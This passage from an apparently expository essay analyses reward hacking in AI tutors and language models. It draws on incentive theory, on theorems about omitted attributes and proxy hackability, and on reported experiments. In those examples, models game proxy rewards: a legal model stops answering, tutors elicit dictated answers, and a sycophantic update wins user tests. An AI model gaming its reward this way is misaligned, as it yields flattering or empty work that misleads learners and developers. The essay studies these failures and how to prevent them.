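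Suppose B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and C₂₂ is 1. If doing one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, C₁₂ is 0 and the best α is 1. If it makes the other harder, with C₁₂ at 0.5, the best α is 0. If C₁₂ is 0.75, the best α is −0.5, so the employer should penalise measured performance even though it is valuable. But if doing one task makes the other easier, with C₁₂ at −0.5, the best α rises to 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder working on someone's home. They assume that how burdensome the work is depends only on the builder's total effort, that the builder willingly does some work for a fixed wage, and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Any positive reward for the measured task then draws all effort to it, so the best contract in their model has no performance bonus. The measured task is finishing on time, and courtesy is one of the unmeasured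 ones. For an AI tutor, courtesy is the measured task because it is easier to score than good diagnosis.

The engagement simulation comes closest to these assumptions. Its tutor takes one action per step, so a step spent on encouragement teaches nothing. The version rewarded only for mastery rarely chose encouragement, which fits the paper's advice that an employer can promote one task by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. In the legal model, a longer discussion similarly competed with the final answer.

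Courtesy and diagnosis don't always compete. "Could you check the ones column again, please?" is polite and shows the pupil where to look. Here C₁₂ is close to zero, so rewarding courtesy doesn't have to reduce diagnosis. In the warmth experiment, which also departs from the theory, the warm models made more errors than the originals even though their replies were shorter, so a lack of space can't explain the harm.

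A language model also has no wage or dislike of effort. The closest equivalent is the KL penalty.

The theory suggests a remedy that was not tested in any of the eight cases. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. Similarly, a developer could have one model decide what to tell the pupil and a second model adjust the tone, and reward only the second for style. GPT-4o did this kind of rewriting in the warmth experiment, but nobody had trained it to maximise a warmth score. A model trained that way might soften corrections, so the developer would still need to check the content of its rewrites.

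### Leaving a valued feature out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and the robot keeps raising its score on the objective as far as those resources allow.

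By their first theorem, if this process settles at a particular state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. That may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad.

The second theorem gives the condition under which severe harm is certain. Optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push the person's value to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed if and only if, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns to each attribute, or rising costs, tend to produce this condition.

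The harm can come late. Suppose a tutor's value is its courtesy plus its diagnosis, where neither can be negative and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The paper uses the same kind of limit for a system that recommends content. Suppose also that the developer rewards only courtesy.

| Courtesy | Diagnosis | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
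| 9.8 | 2 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Value rises until courtesy and diagnosis are equal, then falls below its starting point. The loss is limited here because diagnosis can't go below zero. A real tutor can tell the pupil that a wrong method is right, which is worse than giving no diagnosis.

The lesson plans match the first theorem well. Their index left out variety, which fell to its minimum in every plan, although the model produced this result by imitation. The filmed lectures had no shared limit because the researchers fixed the content in advance, and livelier delivery raised test scores.

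The theorems may not apply when a tutor adds courtesy without using up anything else, as in the sentence about the ones column. A tutor can also violate the assumption that more of each attribute is always better, since enough praise can hide a correction. In that case, optimising courtesy would do more harm than the model predicts.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the example, this would keep diagnosis at 9.8 and leave no room for more courtesy. The remedy is much more useful for a tutor that can become more courteous without diagnosing less well.

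The other remedy is to keep changing the objective, always rewarding the attribute that currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, that means rewarding courtesy at first and stopping when the two are equal. This is guaranteed to work only if the robot changes things slowly enough for people to react and never needlessly sacrifices an attribute left out of the objective. Without the second condition, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

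### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a developer could optimise a proxy with no risk. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A proxy is *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy that scores higher on it can never lower the score on the true goal.

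Suppose a good reply can make three moves. Locating the mistake is worth 3, asking for the missing step is worth 2, and thanking the pupil is worth 1. The proxy counts the moves. Among tutors that always make or always omit each move, this proxy is unhackable, meaning that it never ranks a worse tutor above a better one. The closest case compares a tutor that only asks and thanks with one that only locates the mistake. The first scores 2 on the proxy and the second scores 1, but both are worth 3, so ranking the first higher does no harm. If locating the mistake were worth 4, the proxy would be hackable, because it would rank the first tutor higher even though the second was better.

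Language models choose their words partly at random, so the guarantee fails even at the original values. For example, a tutor that always thanks the pupil and asks for the missing step 60% of the time scores 1.6 on average and is worth 2.2, while one that only locates the mistake scores 1 but is worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case, assuming finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the available policies include every small adjustment to some policy's probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true goal does, unless the proxy or the goal rates every policy the same. The result also holds if we consider only policies that score near the top, or only those that are almost deterministic.

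For a finite list of policies, by contrast, some useful unhackable proxy exists that is not just a copy of the goal's ranking, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Choosing among ten finished tutors can therefore be safer than training one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that politeness, or any other convenient score, is such a proxy. Even among only six filmed lectures, the best one did not get the highest average student rating.

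A hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice, because the definition counts policies that training might never reach. The paper itself calls the definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict one from Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true goal under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the starting policy.

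This definition is closer to a developer's question of whether training could make the tutor worse. The reward for legal style may not qualify as a reasonable proxy under it, because Sahoo and Shenk report that before training, replies that scored higher on their similar measure of lawyerly style were slightly less likely to be correct.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of the remedies in the table reduce how strongly a proxy is optimised or protect something the proxy doesn't measure. Each depends on an assumption that failed, or could not hold, in at least one experiment.

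| Remedy | What it assumes | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rewards | Every valued feature has a score, and the weights suit how much each score varies | A tutor rewarded for mastery and engagement still overused encouragement |
| Multiplying rewards | Any serious failure brings at least one score close to zero | Rewarding length and non-repetition still led to off-topic sentences |
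| Target range | The developer knows a good target | Summaries aimed at a very easy reading level lost information |
| Hard gate | A check can reliably detect failure | Tutors got students to repeat dictated answers |
| KL penalty | Harmful changes are costlier than the reward they bring | The legal model stopped answering |
| Early stopping | Quality rises before it falls, and someone can see the peak | Legal accuracy fell almost from the start |
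| Measure kept out of training | It doesn't share the reward's blind spots | User tests favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o update |

Kim and Seo compared multiplying rewards with adding them, using the same features. A model trained on the multiplied reward beat a reference model's replies 37.2% of the time, and one trained on the added reward did so 36.2% of the time. The difference in preference is small, but the first model also wrote shorter replies (165 tokens on average versus 199) and scored higher on other language tasks (34.9 versus 31.4).

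The theorems about omitted attributes rely on an incentive to push a feature as far as possible, and a target range removes that incentive. In the courtesy example, a target of 6 gives a total value of 14, close to the best possible, but a target of 9.9 gives 11.3, which is worse than not training at all.

A gate instead limits how far an omitted feature can fall. If the example required diagnosis to stay at 5 or more, a developer could reward courtesy without limit and still reach a total value of 13.7, above the starting 11.8. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that constraints can replace incentives when performance is hard to measure.

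But a gate enforces only the minimum it is set to. In the engagement simulation, a rule kept the average demand of the tutor's actions at 0.4 or more. When Olukola and Rahimi rescored the same sessions against a limit of 0.45, the tutor's severity index rose from 0.10 to 0.18, slightly worse than that of the tutor rewarded only for mastery. The threshold can also be hard to choose. Their first guess for the minimum rate of student progress was so strict that every version of the tutor always broke it.

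Another of their tests raises doubts about how well the demand rule worked. When they switched off the rule about prerequisites, the tutor's violations of the demand limit rose from 6% to 60%, although they report that the demand rule stayed on. They suggest the tutor's actions became less varied, but this doesn't explain how it could break a rule the program was enforcing.

The KL penalty in the legal experiment was far too weak to matter. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the style reward rose by 0.26. At step 45, the penalty was only about 0.0001, which is the logged divergence of about 0.007 multiplied by the penalty setting β of 0.02. Kim and Seo used a KL penalty with a higher initial setting of 0.2, but rewarding length alone still eventually lowered quality.

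Early stopping requires a measure of quality to show when to stop. If the reward is unrelated to quality, as in the legal experiment, training may never improve quality, in which case it is best not to train on that reward at all.

The outside measure therefore matters most, but it must be independent of the reward. Sahoo and Shenk's warning signal, the Regret Gap, compares gains in the style reward with gains in correctness. They calibrated it on the first tenth of training, assuming the two would rise together. Accuracy was already falling during that period, so the baseline for normal training included part of the failure.

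A developer who keeps choosing versions of a tutor by the same outside measure also turns that measure into a target. Choosing among a few versions optimises the measure much less strongly than training does, but it is still safer to save a second measure for the final check.

Sahoo and Shenk also propose a penalty of at least 0.5 for giving no answer. This looks barely large enough, because a reply of the original average length scored about 0.4 less than the longer replies the model learned to write. They would also reward a citation only if it appears in a case database, but they tested neither proposal.

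Among these remedies, gates on content have the best direct evidence from tutoring. In one experiment with simulated students, removing them almost doubled how often the tutor gave away answers. Removing a similar veto made a medical tutor less safe. Both results were judged by language models, which can miss the same failures that a tutor learns to exploit.

### The case for style features

Style features can be useful, for example as limits, if developers don't use them to measure teaching quality. A tutor's reply to a ten-year-old probably shouldn't be 400 words long, and a cap on length can prevent this without rewarding the tutor for being brief. Similar limits stopped simplification models from cutting a text to one sentence or padding it with extra words.

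Style features are also good warning signs. Length was a poor reward in the legal experiment, but tracking it would have helped reveal the problem, because the average reply settled just below the token limit, which was a reason to check for missing answers. Uneven word frequency was a similar warning sign for the simplified abstracts.

Another advantage is that people can read a formula and work out what it rewards. The legal reward kept rising with length beyond what the model had room to write, and simple arithmetic would have revealed this before training. A developer can't inspect a large reward model this way.

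A transparent formula can even be a better training target than a reward model. Kim and Seo's best formula picked the preferred reply from a pair 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for a reward model with 13 billion parameters. Yet the model trained on the formula beat the reference replies more often than the one trained on the reward model (37.2% compared with 34.1%) and scored higher on other language tasks (34.9 compared with 28.8). The formula included more than style, though, and required closed questions to be identified. When the researchers assigned the question types at random, the score on other language tasks fell to 28.4.

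Courtesy and clear wording can also be goals in themselves. A pupil may reasonably prefer a tutor who is kind and easy to understand, even if test scores stay the same. A politeness score therefore imperfectly measures part of what the developer wants. This justifies giving courtesy some weight, but not rewarding it alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people value every rewarded attribute, and their theorems still predict harm to attributes left out of the reward.

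A developer who doesn't want a more polite tutor to be worse at diagnosing errors can use the politeness score only as a tie-breaker. The tutor drafts several replies to the pupil who got 34 for 43 − 17, and a content check keeps only those that locate the slip and ask for the missing step. The tutor then sends the remaining draft with the highest politeness score. Politeness classifiers make mistakes, so the tutor would sometimes send a blunter draft, but if the content check has worked, that draft would still help the pupil with the subtraction.
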